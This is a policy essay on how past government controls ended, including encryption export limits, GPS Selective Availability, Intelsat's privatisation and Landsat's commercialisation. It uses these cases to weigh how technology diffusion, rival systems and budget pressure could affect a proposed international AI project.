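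Free software was harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and it quickly spread abroad. Customs officials opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge the book. In a separate case brought by the student Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution.

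Diffie and Landau credit free software with a large part in the government's defeat because no single manufacturer controlled it. Most of the participants Jarvis and Martin interviewed disagree. They remembered PGP as too difficult for ordinary people, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "background noise". Jarvis and Martin conclude that key escrow failed mainly because companies, led by Microsoft, persuaded politicians that it would lose them foreign markets. Their sample is small, since little more than a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part. One dissenter, Richard George of the NSA, thought the court rulings mattered most. Baker recalled that nobody examined the companies' argument closely, and said that escrow might have been made acceptable abroad by keeping, for example, Turkish customers' keys in Turkey.

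The spread of the technology probably did more to undo the controls here by giving American companies an argument against them than by causing a measured loss of intelligence. The companies could cite competing foreign products, and they had enough influence to get politicians' attention.

### From 40 bits to any length

| Date | What the government made easier to export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products using approved methods, with keys of up to 40 bits |
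| January 1997 | 56-bit products for two years, from companies that promised key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products to almost any buyer; 128-bit and stronger products to banks, health organizations and online merchants in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government buyers; widely sold retail products to governments too |
| October 2000 | Most products to the European Union and eight other countries, with no waiting period and no separate rule for governments |

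By 1999 Congress was considering a bill to remove most of the limits. Five House committees had approved versions of it, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that they partly contradicted one another. Supporters lacked the votes to override a veto. In September the administration announced that it would make similar changes by regulation, which let it keep powers that a new law might have removed.

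The officials who presented the policy disagreed about whether it relaxed export controls. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Steinberg said that it would let industry compete with foreign companies. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, denied that it was a relaxation and said that his department had written the first draft because the old rules were too complicated to be safe. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that it substantially relaxed export controls, then answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it relaxed restrictions. She still saw encryption as a threat, and said that more criminals and terrorists would use it as a result of the policy. She and Hamre wanted money for new ways to read encrypted evidence, and Hamre wanted reports on exports so that his researchers would know what they faced.

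The rule that followed in January 2000 is better evidence of the cause than anything said at the briefing. In it, the Bureau of Export Administration committed itself in advance to following foreign practice. It promised that if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members and partners, the United States would make sure that its own exporters did not suffer. The EU did so in June, and the White House announced matching changes on 17 July. The rule also made a concession to free software by letting anyone post freely usable source code on the internet without a review, as long as they sent the bureau the address or a copy.

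Besides foreign supply, Diffie and Landau mention pressure from the growth of internet commerce, Vice President Gore's need for support in Silicon Valley, and the armed forces' wish to buy cheaper commercial software with good security built in. But Gore's campaign can explain only the last concessions, because the government had been making them since 1992.

Vermeer judges that the limits on encryption probably reduced its spread around the world, although motivated users still got it. Because of the limits, engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes from those options in 2023.

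### Correcting the blurred GPS signal

GPS users learned to undo the control without building their own satellites. Selective Availability, the error the US government deliberately added to the civilian signal, could put a position off by about 100 metres. Engineers found they could place a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, compare the position it calculated with the true one, and broadcast the difference. Other receivers in the area could then subtract the error, because it was nearly the same for all of them. By the mid-1990s, while another part of the government was still adding the error, the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections along the coasts that gave ships positions accurate to ten metres or better.

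The Defense Department had already switched off the blurring during the Gulf War, because many American soldiers carried civilian receivers. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council recommended ending it, and Clinton did so in May 2000. The United States still ran the satellites, and corrected receivers were useless without their signals. Encryption users didn't depend on the United States in this way, since a German program would work just as well if American companies stopped selling theirs.

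### How long a fixed capability stays out of reach

A simple model shows how falling costs let outsiders match a technology. Suppose that matching a particular capability costs C today and that the cost falls k-fold each year. After t years it costs C/k^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

If C is $1 billion and B is $10 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 2.6 years when k is 6 and 4.2 years when k is 3.

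| Outsider's budget | Wait if cost falls sixfold a year | Wait if cost falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| $10 million | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| $1 million | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

A small budget delays an actor's access to the technology by less than one might expect, because each tenfold cut in the budget adds the same number of years to the wait.

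The formula applies to a fixed capability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The leader benefits from the cheaper methods too, so outsiders do not necessarily catch up. If both keep their budgets constant and learn of new methods at the same time, the outsider with $10 million stays 2.6 years behind at the sixfold rate. If the leader's budget grows faster, the gap widens.

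Diffusion therefore has different effects on the two dangers that motivate control of AI. A state that fears a rival mainly wants to stay ahead, and it can do so even when almost anyone can afford to match its models from three years ago. A state that fears what small groups could do with a dangerous capability gains much less from being ahead, although better models may help it defend against older ones.

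### How fast AI spreads

The values of k in the example are close to published estimates for AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale and estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. A 2024 estimate was that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Both are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability could fall faster or more slowly. Falling chip prices would shorten the wait, but secrecy could lengthen it, because an outsider benefits only from methods that it learns about or discovers.

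Better methods also undermine rules that define a dangerous model by its training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. By his account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27, ten times higher, so none of those models would have needed the project's approval. If methods improve at Ho and colleagues' rate, the members would have to cut the limit to a sixth every year to keep covering the same capability, reaching about 5 × 10^24 after three years. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the treaty. With encryption, by contrast, a fixed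 limit on key length became harder on exporters every year, because faster computers reduced the protection that a key of that length gave.

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, outsiders can have its capabilities for the price of running it, without paying for training. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best public models, though the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. A lag of months is much shorter than the waits in the table. At a sixfold rate, a six-month lag corresponds to a budget only about 2.4 times smaller than the leader's, so the open-weight developers are probably either spending heavily or learning from the leaders' models.

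Others can copy a model without its owner's consent. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A developer can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. One of the accused companies, Moonshot, makes the open-weight Kimi models. Distillation gives the copier less than the weights themselves would, but it requires only a customer's access. A joint project that kept its weights secure could therefore still have some of its model's capabilities copied through any product that let customers query it.

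### What spreads slowly

The ability to make advanced chips has spread much less. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, and three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography from a research project into a mass-production tool took about two decades and depended on specialized suppliers in several countries. Outsiders cannot gain that experience by downloading files or studying a finished chip.

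China is trying to build extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines anyway. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if China succeeds by 2030, the technology will have taken far longer to spread than any AI model has.

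Chips can reach countries that cannot make them. Buyers can smuggle them or rent them in another country, and governments can change the export rules. Vermeer adds that hardware controls may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Falling training costs bring that point closer for any given level of capability.

The same model gives a rough estimate of what a chip coalition could gain. Suppose its restrictions make compute four times as expensive for outsiders. Outsiders would then reach any given capability about nine months later at a sixfold rate of progress, or about fifteen months later at a threefold rate. A coalition that wants to stay ahead of a rival benefits from this delay with each new generation of models, for as long as the restrictions hold. If the aim is instead to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone else, the delay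 comes only once, and the members have those months to prepare their defences.

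## When rival systems outside the arrangement compete

A technology can spread without doing much harm to a pooled arrangement. The Soviet Union knew how to build communications satellites and set up its own international network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny compared with Intelsat. An *outside system*, a working rival run by someone not bound by the arrangement, becomes dangerous when the arrangement's customers would rather use it. When they leave, the arrangement loses their payments but keeps the public duties those payments helped fund. Its members then have to pay for the duties another way, drop them, or let the organization behave more like its rivals.

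Intelsat's members faced this choice in the 1990s and turned the organization into a company.

### A system with no serious rival

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with public duties, to raise money and find foreign partners for a worldwide satellite system. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build their own system, but decided that their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes followed each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. Limits on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%, although important decisions also needed votes worth 12.5% from other members.

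Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by July 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing. Eighty-five countries agreed on its permanent terms in 1971. The terms ended the guaranteed American majority. Each member named a company or agency, called a signatory, to invest in Intelsat, and each signatory's board vote was tied to its actual traffic. The American share shrank as other countries used the system more. By the mid-1990s it was 19%, still nearly twice the share of Britain, the next largest holder.

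### The clause against economic harm

The permanent agreements allowed separate international satellite systems, but Article XIV(d) required a member to consult Intelsat before it or one of its companies set one up. Intelsat then judged whether the new system would interfere with its signals or do it "significant economic harm". The clause was meant to prevent "cream-skimming", in which a rival serves only the profitable routes and leaves the rest to Intelsat. The United States had itself pressed for this protection during the negotiations, according to *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* (1997), which Gleason gave to a Senate subcommittee as an official of the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

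Intelsat had no obvious way to stop a member that ignored its judgement. In *Communication Breakdown?*, the law professor Katkin (2005) found that Intelsat never used the clause to block anyone. It approved Eutelsat, a European regional system, in 1979, and others in Southeast Asia and the Middle East soon afterwards.

In 1983 several American companies applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to run satellites in competition with Intelsat. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate systems. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems linking the United States and Europe. Of its 109 members, only the United States did not support the resolution. Yet Intelsat did not invoke Article XIV(d), and the FCC went ahead. In 1988 PanAmSat launched the first privately owned American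 satellite for international services.

The clause still had some effect. Reagan's administration required the new companies to consult Intelsat and barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, which supplied most of Intelsat's business. An FCC official cited in GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) said the government had thought the ban necessary to win Intelsat's approval. PanAmSat therefore concentrated on television and private business networks. In 1994 it earned only 4% of its revenue from long-distance telephone calls, according to OECD's record of a meeting on competition policy, *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996).

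Intelsat later relaxed the test in steps. In 1992 it decided that only basic telephone service could do it significant harm. It then let rivals carry more and more of that service, and it dropped the test in April 1997. A State Department official attributed the relaxation to American pressure. The clause had limited competition in Intelsat's largest market for about twelve years, but only because the US government was willing to restrain its own companies.

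### Cheaper calls by cable

Article XIV(d) applied only to satellites, and the rival that did most damage to Intelsat's telephone business was the undersea cable. Gleason gave these figures for cables across the North Atlantic:

| Cable | Opened | Voice paths added | Cost per voice path |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-4 | 1965 | 138 | $365,000 |
| TAT-8 (the first with optical fibre) | 1988 | 37,800 | $3,600 |
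| TAT-12/13 | Mid-1990s | 600,000 | About $1,000 |

Fibre also gave callers a better line, because a signal sent through a high-orbit satellite arrives about half a second late. Fibre cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. By then they carried three times as many ordinary calls between the United States and overseas countries as satellites did, according to FCC figures that Katkin cites.

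The US government had once protected Intelsat from cables too. From 1971, an FCC guideline made the telephone company AT&T divide its transatlantic traffic fairly evenly between cables and satellites. The FCC dropped the guideline in 1988, the year the TAT-8 cable opened. Many of the new cables belonged to national telephone companies that were also signatories and part-owners of Intelsat, so they could move their calls to cables without breaking the agreement or leaving the organization.

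Intelsat's revenue rose from $706 million in 1994 to $911 million in 1996, and its telephone business was still growing, though more slowly than the market. Governments had pooled their money in the 1960s partly because the risk seemed too great for private companies, but by the 1990s many companies were willing to take it. The case for a public system was now strongest in the 73 developing countries that had no cable and depended entirely on satellites for their links to the rest of the world.

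### One price for busy and thin routes

The treaty required Intelsat to charge all customers the same rate for the same type of service, wherever they were. This could become a handicap against rival systems.

Suppose Intelsat spends 2 to carry a unit of traffic on busy routes and 10 on thin ones, and that traffic is split equally between them. A single price of 6 covers its costs, because the surplus of 4 on each busy unit pays for the shortfall of 4 on each thin one. A rival then offers to serve the busy routes at 3. If Intelsat keeps its price at 6, its busy-route customers leave and it loses 4 on every remaining unit. If it cuts its price to 3, it has to do so on every route, and it then earns 1 on each busy unit but loses 7 on each thin one.

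Intelsat could also raise its price. If a fraction s of the busy traffic has left, the single price that covers its costs is

p = (2(1 − s) + 10) / (2 − s).

| Busy traffic lost to the rival | Price Intelsat needs to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| Half | 7.33 |
| Three quarters | 8.40 |
| All | 10.00 |

Each increase gives the remaining busy-route customers another reason to leave. The rival wins them even though it charges more than the 2 it costs Intelsat to serve them, so their departure does not show that the rival is more efficient.

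The evidence that Intelsat's busy routes subsidized its thin ones is weak. Christine Varney, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in a 1995 paper that numerous studies, including one commissioned by Intelsat, had failed to find a subsidy. She added that PanAmSat had started between the United States and South America, although a competitor seeking only the most profitable traffic should have started with the dense North Atlantic routes. Gleason, who quoted her, noted that PanAmSat had entered a television market that Intelsat did not serve widely, and that limits on its telephone traffic had presumably influenced the choice. PanAmSat's choice is therefore poor evidence about whether North Atlantic telephone calls subsidized other routes. Varney also wrote in the same paper that Intelsat's uniform rates probably included cross-subsidies.

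Satellite costs are a better reason to doubt the subsidy. Once a satellite is in orbit, its operator can serve another country within range for almost nothing, whereas a telephone company has to string wire to each remote customer. The thin routes in the example would then cost far less than 10. Katkin notes that Intelsat's competitors often described its thin routes as a source of monopoly profit. Those routes were also a small part of the business. In 1997–98, Intelsat services earned $263 million on all American international routes, of which $19 million came from routes that no other carrier served.

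A uniform price can be a handicap even without a subsidy. Suppose instead that every route costs 2 per unit to serve, and that customers on thin routes would pay 10 because they have no alternative. If competition pushes the price on busy routes down to 3, Intelsat must charge 3 on thin routes too. It still covers its costs, but its owners give up 7 on each unit sold on thin routes. Forethought similarly argues that rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat because competition in their own markets forced it to cut prices in developing countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The studies that Varney cited do not count against this explanation, because they tested for a subsidy, not for forgone profits.

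### Complaints from both sides

Intelsat's rivals complained that it was privileged. It paid no taxes and was immune from lawsuits, including antitrust suits. In 71% of its member countries the signatory was also the regulator that decided which satellite companies could do business there. Companies told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites, or charged prohibitive fees on the smaller dishes that private systems often used.

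Intelsat's director general, Conny Kullman, complained to a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that the organization had to connect every point on the globe, could not sell directly to end users, and made decisions by consensus among 143 members. Its board later said that unlimited liability made the owners cautious and that competitors could watch Intelsat make decisions.

Both complaints were partly true, and both came from people who would gain if others believed them. The privileges did not stop private systems from growing, and the constraints had not ruined Intelsat. Intelsat borrowed at 6.75% in January 1993, while PanAmSat paid 9.75% that summer, even though interest rates had been falling. Intelsat's long record of profits may explain some of that gap.

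The complaints mattered politically because they led to the same remedy. Rob Frieden, a specialist in communications law, observed in 1996 that American officials thought some kind of change was reasonable because both Intelsat and its competitors wanted one.

Developing countries resisted most, because they feared losing basic services. In GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a Treasury official replied that no private company had ever refused to serve a country. That was only partly reassuring, because a company can offer service at a price a poor country cannot afford. Until then, such countries had always been able to turn to Intelsat.

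### The ORBIT Act and the sale

In 1996 the US government proposed a compromise under which a private company would take about half of Intelsat's assets and a smaller treaty organization would keep enough satellites to connect every country. In 1998 the House of Representatives went further and voted 403 to 16 for a bill to privatize the whole system, but the Senate did not take it up. In 1999 Intelsat's member governments decided to turn it into an ordinary company.

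Congress passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000, after that resolution, so the act cannot explain the decision in principle to privatize, although the earlier bill may have hastened it. The State Department had said that a law was no longer needed. But the act did much to set the terms. It barred Intelsat from expanding its services to the United States until it had privatized as Congress wanted, and would have shut it out of most of the American market if it missed the deadlines. The new company had to give up Intelsat's immunities and bring in new owners to dilute the signatories' shares. In return, it could sell services within the United States, which Intelsat had not been allowed to do.

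In 2000 Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit. On 18 July 2001 it transferred its satellites to a new company, Intelsat Ltd. Private investors bought the company in January 2005 for $5 billion, $3 billion of it in cash and the rest in debt that they took on.

Public ownership came to seem unnecessary mainly because of competition, but much of that competition depended on American decisions. The United States licensed the satellite companies, pressed Intelsat to relax the harm test and stopped guaranteeing it transatlantic traffic. No private satellite could have served American customers without the FCC's permission. Cables would probably have taken much of the telephone traffic whatever Washington did about satellites. Competition from cables alone might have left a smaller public system serving television companies and countries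 without cables, much like the compromise of 1996. As Forethought points out, the end of the Cold War had also given the United States less reason to win over developing countries with satellite links.

### What ITSO kept

ITSO, the body that remained, kept the treaty, the assembly of member governments and a director general, but it had no satellites and no part in running the company. In 2005 it had four professional staff, with offices in Intelsat's headquarters.

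Its main power comes from a contract that binds the company to public duties. The most specific duty was not to raise prices until 2013 for customers in countries that relied heavily on Intelsat. Sixty-nine countries qualified because they were poor or had few telephone lines, and about 40 other countries and territories qualified for some or all of their traffic because they had no affordable alternative.

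The promise was worth less than the old uniform rate. Satellite costs were falling, and under the old rule these countries would have shared in any price cuts that competition brought to richer countries. Now their prices could stay the same, although the FCC separately required annual cuts for telephone service on routes with little traffic to the United States.

The duty to serve these countries also fell on Intelsat alone. Katkin contrasts this with a 1996 American law that made every company carrying telephone calls between states pay into a fund for customers who were expensive to serve. In the first pricing example, such a fund could charge 4 for each unit of busy traffic, whoever carried it. The rival would then have to charge 7, while Intelsat could cover its costs at 6. To win customers, the rival would have to carry the traffic at a lower cost than Intelsat. Katkin thinks the burden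 on Intelsat was too small to endanger it, but such a fund would matter more to an organization with expensive duties.

### Who could compete with an AI project

A joint AI project like MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would also have duties its rivals did not share. It would be expected to test its models thoroughly, slow down at dangerous moments and give countries outside the project a share of the benefits. Customers might accept somewhat worse models if they were safer, but many would leave during a long pause if an outsider offered something better.

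China is the most obvious outsider. Its companies already sell capable models, and they have a large home market that no foreign agreement can close to them. Their open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so they could offer companies and governments around the world a serious alternative, which Intersputnik never did for most of Intelsat's customers.

Companies in other countries outside the project could compete too. France is not among the founders in MacAskill's draft, and the French company Mistral develops its own large models. The United Arab Emirates has funded the Falcon family of models. Both countries depend on imported chips, so the project's members would have more influence over them than over China. But they could attract researchers and companies from member countries who disliked the project's limits.

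Open-weight models are harder to exclude than PanAmSat, whose customers needed a dish, a licence and a company that kept its satellite working. A business that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer has closed or agreed to join the project. Members could still regulate the large datacenters that serve such models to millions of people, but finding everyone who runs one privately would be much harder.

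PanAmSat's example suggests that the project should also expect competition from companies in its leading member. American AI companies would lose the right to develop their own frontier models, so they would have good reason to ask Washington for exceptions. MacAskill's draft would allow some exceptions, because the project could approve training runs above its limit. As with Article XIV(d), the organization would judge each case, and its members could become more lenient over time. If these approvals counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could use its majority of the votes to approve its own companies' training runs.

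### Whether exclusion terms could hold

The draft has penalties that Article XIV(d) lacked, above all the loss of AI-related trade with the members. These penalties could work well against a small country that needs the members' chips and customers. They would be much less effective against China, and least effective against the United States. With the ORBIT Act, the United States threatened to close its market, the most valuable one, to the international organization. An AI project that depended on American companies and customers would be open to the same kind of pressure.

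Members' control of chips gives them an advantage, but it may not last. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. The United States agreed only if the satellites would not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In 1988 an Ariane launched the first satellite of PanAmSat, a competitor to Intelsat. Chips are harder to copy than rockets were, and delaying rivals by a few years might be enough for an AI project. But countries that lose access to an input have a strong reason to develop their own, and may then supply it to others.

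The wording of the limit also matters. Article XIV(d) covered only satellites, so members remained free to lay cables. A limit on training compute would similarly leave developers free to adopt better methods, use distillation, or use more computing power when a model answers questions. A rule based on what a model can do would leave fewer gaps, but it would require tests that members trusted and developers could not easily cheat.

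Exclusion also depends on what members want. For years, the most effective barriers to private satellites were decisions by national regulators, many of whom had a financial stake in Intelsat. Members that shared in an AI project's profits would have a similar reason to keep rivals out of their markets. This would help the project remain exclusive, but it could also protect the project from competition when its models were expensive or poor. Businesses in member countries would then press their governments for access to better ones.

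A project would be less vulnerable if its members applied the most important duties to everyone. They could require every advanced model sold in their countries to pass the same safety tests, whoever made it, and charge every seller for the cost of sharing benefits with poorer countries. Outsiders could then compete on quality and price but would gain less from skipping the tests. These rules would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it elsewhere, so they could not replace a limit on training.

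Intelsat had a near-monopoly of international communications satellites for more than a decade. MacAskill's project might not need a near-monopoly for that long, but it would face capable rivals from the start. When Intelsat began, the United States was the only country outside the Soviet bloc that could build such a system.

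## When governments want to save or raise money

Intelsat was profitable when its members gave it up. Other public systems cost their governments money every year or could be sold for a good price, and either can give officials a reason to give them up even when the systems face no rival.

A programme that earns less than it costs, as Landsat did, needs a new grant of money each year, and officials looking for savings can shrink it, charge its users more or find a company to take it over. A profitable enterprise is tempting to sell because the government can collect many years' earnings at once, as the US government did with USEC, whose sale proceeds went to the Treasury. When a jointly owned system's equipment wears out, all the members have to put in new capital together. If they refuse, as Inmarsat's investors did when it needed new satellites, the managers have to find outside investors,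 who will want shares and votes that a treaty organization cannot easily give them.

Budget rules can make a sale look better than it is. Suppose an enterprise would earn its government $100 million a year for the next 20 years. A buyer offers $1 billion, and to close the deal the government promises to pay $500 million towards the buyer's clean-up costs in year 15. Over a five-year budget the government gains $1 billion and loses $500 million in earnings, so officials can report a gain of $500 million. But at a 5% discount rate the lost earnings are worth $1,246 million today and the promise $241 million, which leaves the government about $490 million worse off. In 1987 the US Congress tried to guard against this by no longer counting the proceeds of such sales towards its deficit targets. Since 1997 it has counted them only if the sale is not expected to cost the government money in the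 long run.

A programme that loses money has an accounting problem because its cost appears in one agency's budget while its benefits are spread over everyone else's.

### Why Congress let Landsat go

Many federal agencies used Landsat's images, for instance to estimate Soviet grain harvests or to manage public land. Williamson (1997) explains in *The Landsat Legacy* that the federal government was the largest customer, but no single agency needed the images enough to pay for the satellites. An agency that volunteered would have paid the whole cost and received only a fraction of the benefit. In the early 1980s the programme passed from NASA to NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, which knew how to run satellites but didn't need images of land for its own work.

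The White House budget office wanted sales to cover the running costs, so prices rose steeply.

| Date | Seller | Detail in the image | Price per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | US Geological Survey (USGS) | 80 metres | $200 |
| October 1981 | US government | 80 metres | $650 |
| 1982 | NOAA | 30 metres | $2,000 |
| 1985 | NOAA | 30 metres | $4,400 |
| 1985 | EOSAT | 30 metres | $3,300 |
| 1992 | EOSAT | 30 metres | $4,400 |

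NASA's history of the programme puts the price increase at 600%, but it seems to compare the old, coarse images with the newer, sharper ones. The increase for any one product was smaller, but still enough to reduce demand. Sales dropped after the 1981 increase and slumped again when NOAA raised prices. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Struggles and Success*, only the largest customers remained by the time EOSAT took over, mainly the military and oil and mining companies.

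None of this suggested that a company could survive by selling the images, and three studies that the Commerce Department commissioned did not support the idea either. The Reagan administration still wanted to stop paying for Landsat. The programme's supporters in Congress feared that, without a transfer to a private company, the administration would close it when the last satellite wore out, so they tried to write the best terms they could for a transfer.

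The resulting law, the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*, reflects both motives. Congress declared that it wanted to keep the images coming while minimizing "the duration and amount of further Federal investment". The Commerce Department could hire a company to market the images only if this was likely to save the government money. Yet Congress also expressed doubt that private companies could build a complete system on their own, and it barred the government from guaranteeing that it would buy images from the new satellites, even though the operator would depend on government purchases.

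### EOSAT and the order to switch off

Seven firms responded to the government's invitation, and two, Kodak and EOSAT, reached the final negotiations. The government kept changing the terms until Kodak withdrew, and EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, took over in 1985. Besides the promised subsidy of $250 million towards two new satellites, the government agreed to pay for their launches and for running Landsat 4 and 5 for their expected lifetimes, according to the Congressional Research Service. EOSAT set the prices and kept the revenue from sales.

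The law required EOSAT to offer its basic images to everyone on the same terms, so unlike an ordinary company, it could not charge an oil company extra for seeing a picture first or give a university a discount. The administration also withheld part of the subsidy, and after several years of argument over it, the parties agreed to build only one new satellite, Landsat 6.

In February 1986 France launched SPOT, a satellite that could show details as small as 10 metres and photograph the same place again within days. France had planned from the start to sell the images commercially. EOSAT's sales grew too, although Landsat's supporters had expected SPOT to take its customers. Williamson gives some of the credit to SPOT's salesmen, who showed customers what satellite images were good for. Competition therefore cannot explain why EOSAT failed to pay for Landsat. Running the satellites cost an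 estimated $25 million to $40 million a year, and sales could recover only about $10 million.

In 1989 funding for Landsat ran out, and NOAA told EOSAT to prepare to turn off two satellites that still worked. Users in the United States and abroad protested, as did Congress, and Vice President Quayle took up the matter. The sums at stake were small. Fitzwater (1989), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Landsat Satellite Program Funding*, announced that President Bush had approved $5 million for that year and $19 million for the next, and acknowledged that commercializing the whole programme would not be feasible before the end of the century.

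The satellites survived, but NASA notes that between 1984 and 1999 their operators missed many observations because nobody was waiting to buy them. This made sense for a company. But much of Landsat's value lies in comparing a place with how it looked decades earlier, and nobody can take the missing pictures now.

### The return to government

By 1992 the case for public ownership of Landsat had grown stronger. American forces had used Landsat and SPOT images to make maps for the Gulf War, climate researchers had begun to value Landsat's 20-year archive, and officials worried that without a Landsat 7 the French would control the world market. Competition, which helped to end public ownership of Intelsat, therefore helped to restore it for Landsat.

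Congress concluded in the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* that full commercialization was impossible "within the foreseeable future" and that high prices had held back research. It put NASA and the Defense Department in charge of Landsat and directed that anyone be able to buy Landsat 7's images for the cost of filling the order. But the Defense Department wanted a sharper camera that would have added $400 million to the cost, and NASA could not afford to operate it. The department left the programme in December 1993, a few months after Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit.

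The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, had held a workshop of users and companies that May. Its report *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992) called the experiment "only partially successful". EOSAT had cut costs and earned enough to support its own work, but sales could not pay for the satellites. At $4,400 a scene, the government would have needed to sell 50,000 scenes to recover the roughly $220 million it was spending on Landsat 6. Landsat 7, expected to cost $880 million including five years of operation, would have required sales of 40,000 scenes a year. Before USGS made the images free, the most it delivered in a year was 25,000, in fiscal 2001, according to *Opening Landsat Archive Helped Realize Its True Value*.

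OTA thought the experiment had left open whether private imaging could work. Engineers had designed Landsat for government scientists, and EOSAT had to sell its images under rules that no company would have chosen. A company that designed a cheaper satellite for paying customers might do better. In October 1992 a small firm, WorldView, applied for a licence to run a satellite whose images would show details as small as three metres, and Lockheed and others followed. Williamson attributes their interest mainly to personal computers, mapping software and the internet, which made images far easier to use and had little to do with Landsat policy. He concludes that "a new market cannot be legislated". The customers who might have made Landsat worth buying did not yet exist in 1984, when the government needed a buyer.

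Giving the images away may even have been better for the Treasury. OTA expected the business of turning geographic data into maps and surveys to pass $2 billion a year in sales by 1993, and noted that taxes on such firms could exceed anything the government earned from the images. When USGS stopped charging in 2008, use rose to more than a million scenes in fiscal 2009. An advisory group later studied whether to bring back fees and told USGS that the revenue would not be worth the costs.

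But the pressure has returned. In May 2025, the Trump administration asked to restructure the next Landsat mission while NASA looked for cheaper options (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A NASA team then compared ten designs (*Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair's Report*, 2025). The news site OKDiario quotes NASA's budget request for fiscal 2027 as supporting "one final government satellite" before "a phased transition to a commercial solution". In October 2026, NASA began paying a company to test its images against Landsat's standards, according to *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration* (Faleti, 2026). Private imaging companies now have customers, which EOSAT mostly lacked. But people who use Landsat for free may not pay for a replacement, in which case the government would still be the main buyer.

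### Reversals that had little to do with the budget

Several of the other reversals did little or nothing for public finances. Ending the blurring of GPS brought in no money, since the government kept paying for the satellites and letting everyone use them for free. Closing CoCom's small office saved almost nothing, and the limits on encryption had cost the government little to run. Intelsat was also profitable. These cases show that a reversal does not require a shortage of money.

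Wanting to save money is not enough on its own to end state control. Congress refused to sell the weather satellites along with Landsat. Several foreign governments had warned that they would start charging the United States for weather data they had been exchanging freely, so a sale might have cost money as well as saving it. NOAA also needed the weather satellites for its own forecasts, but did not need Landsat for them. The weather satellites are still public, though governments have found other ways to save on them. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* that the Trump administration cut the next series from six satellites to four and its cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. He adds that officials wanted to limit climate research as well as save money.

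A shortage of money seems most likely to end public control when no agency depends on the programme enough to fight for its budget. Even then, public control ends only if officials prefer a private owner to a smaller public programme, and in the 1980s many officials believed in private ownership for its own sake.

### What an AI project would cost

Training a single frontier model costs less than one might expect. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is more computation than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, and less money than the US government spent on Landsat 6. A run at the 10^27 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty would cost about $1.4 billion, which any of the proposed founding members could afford.

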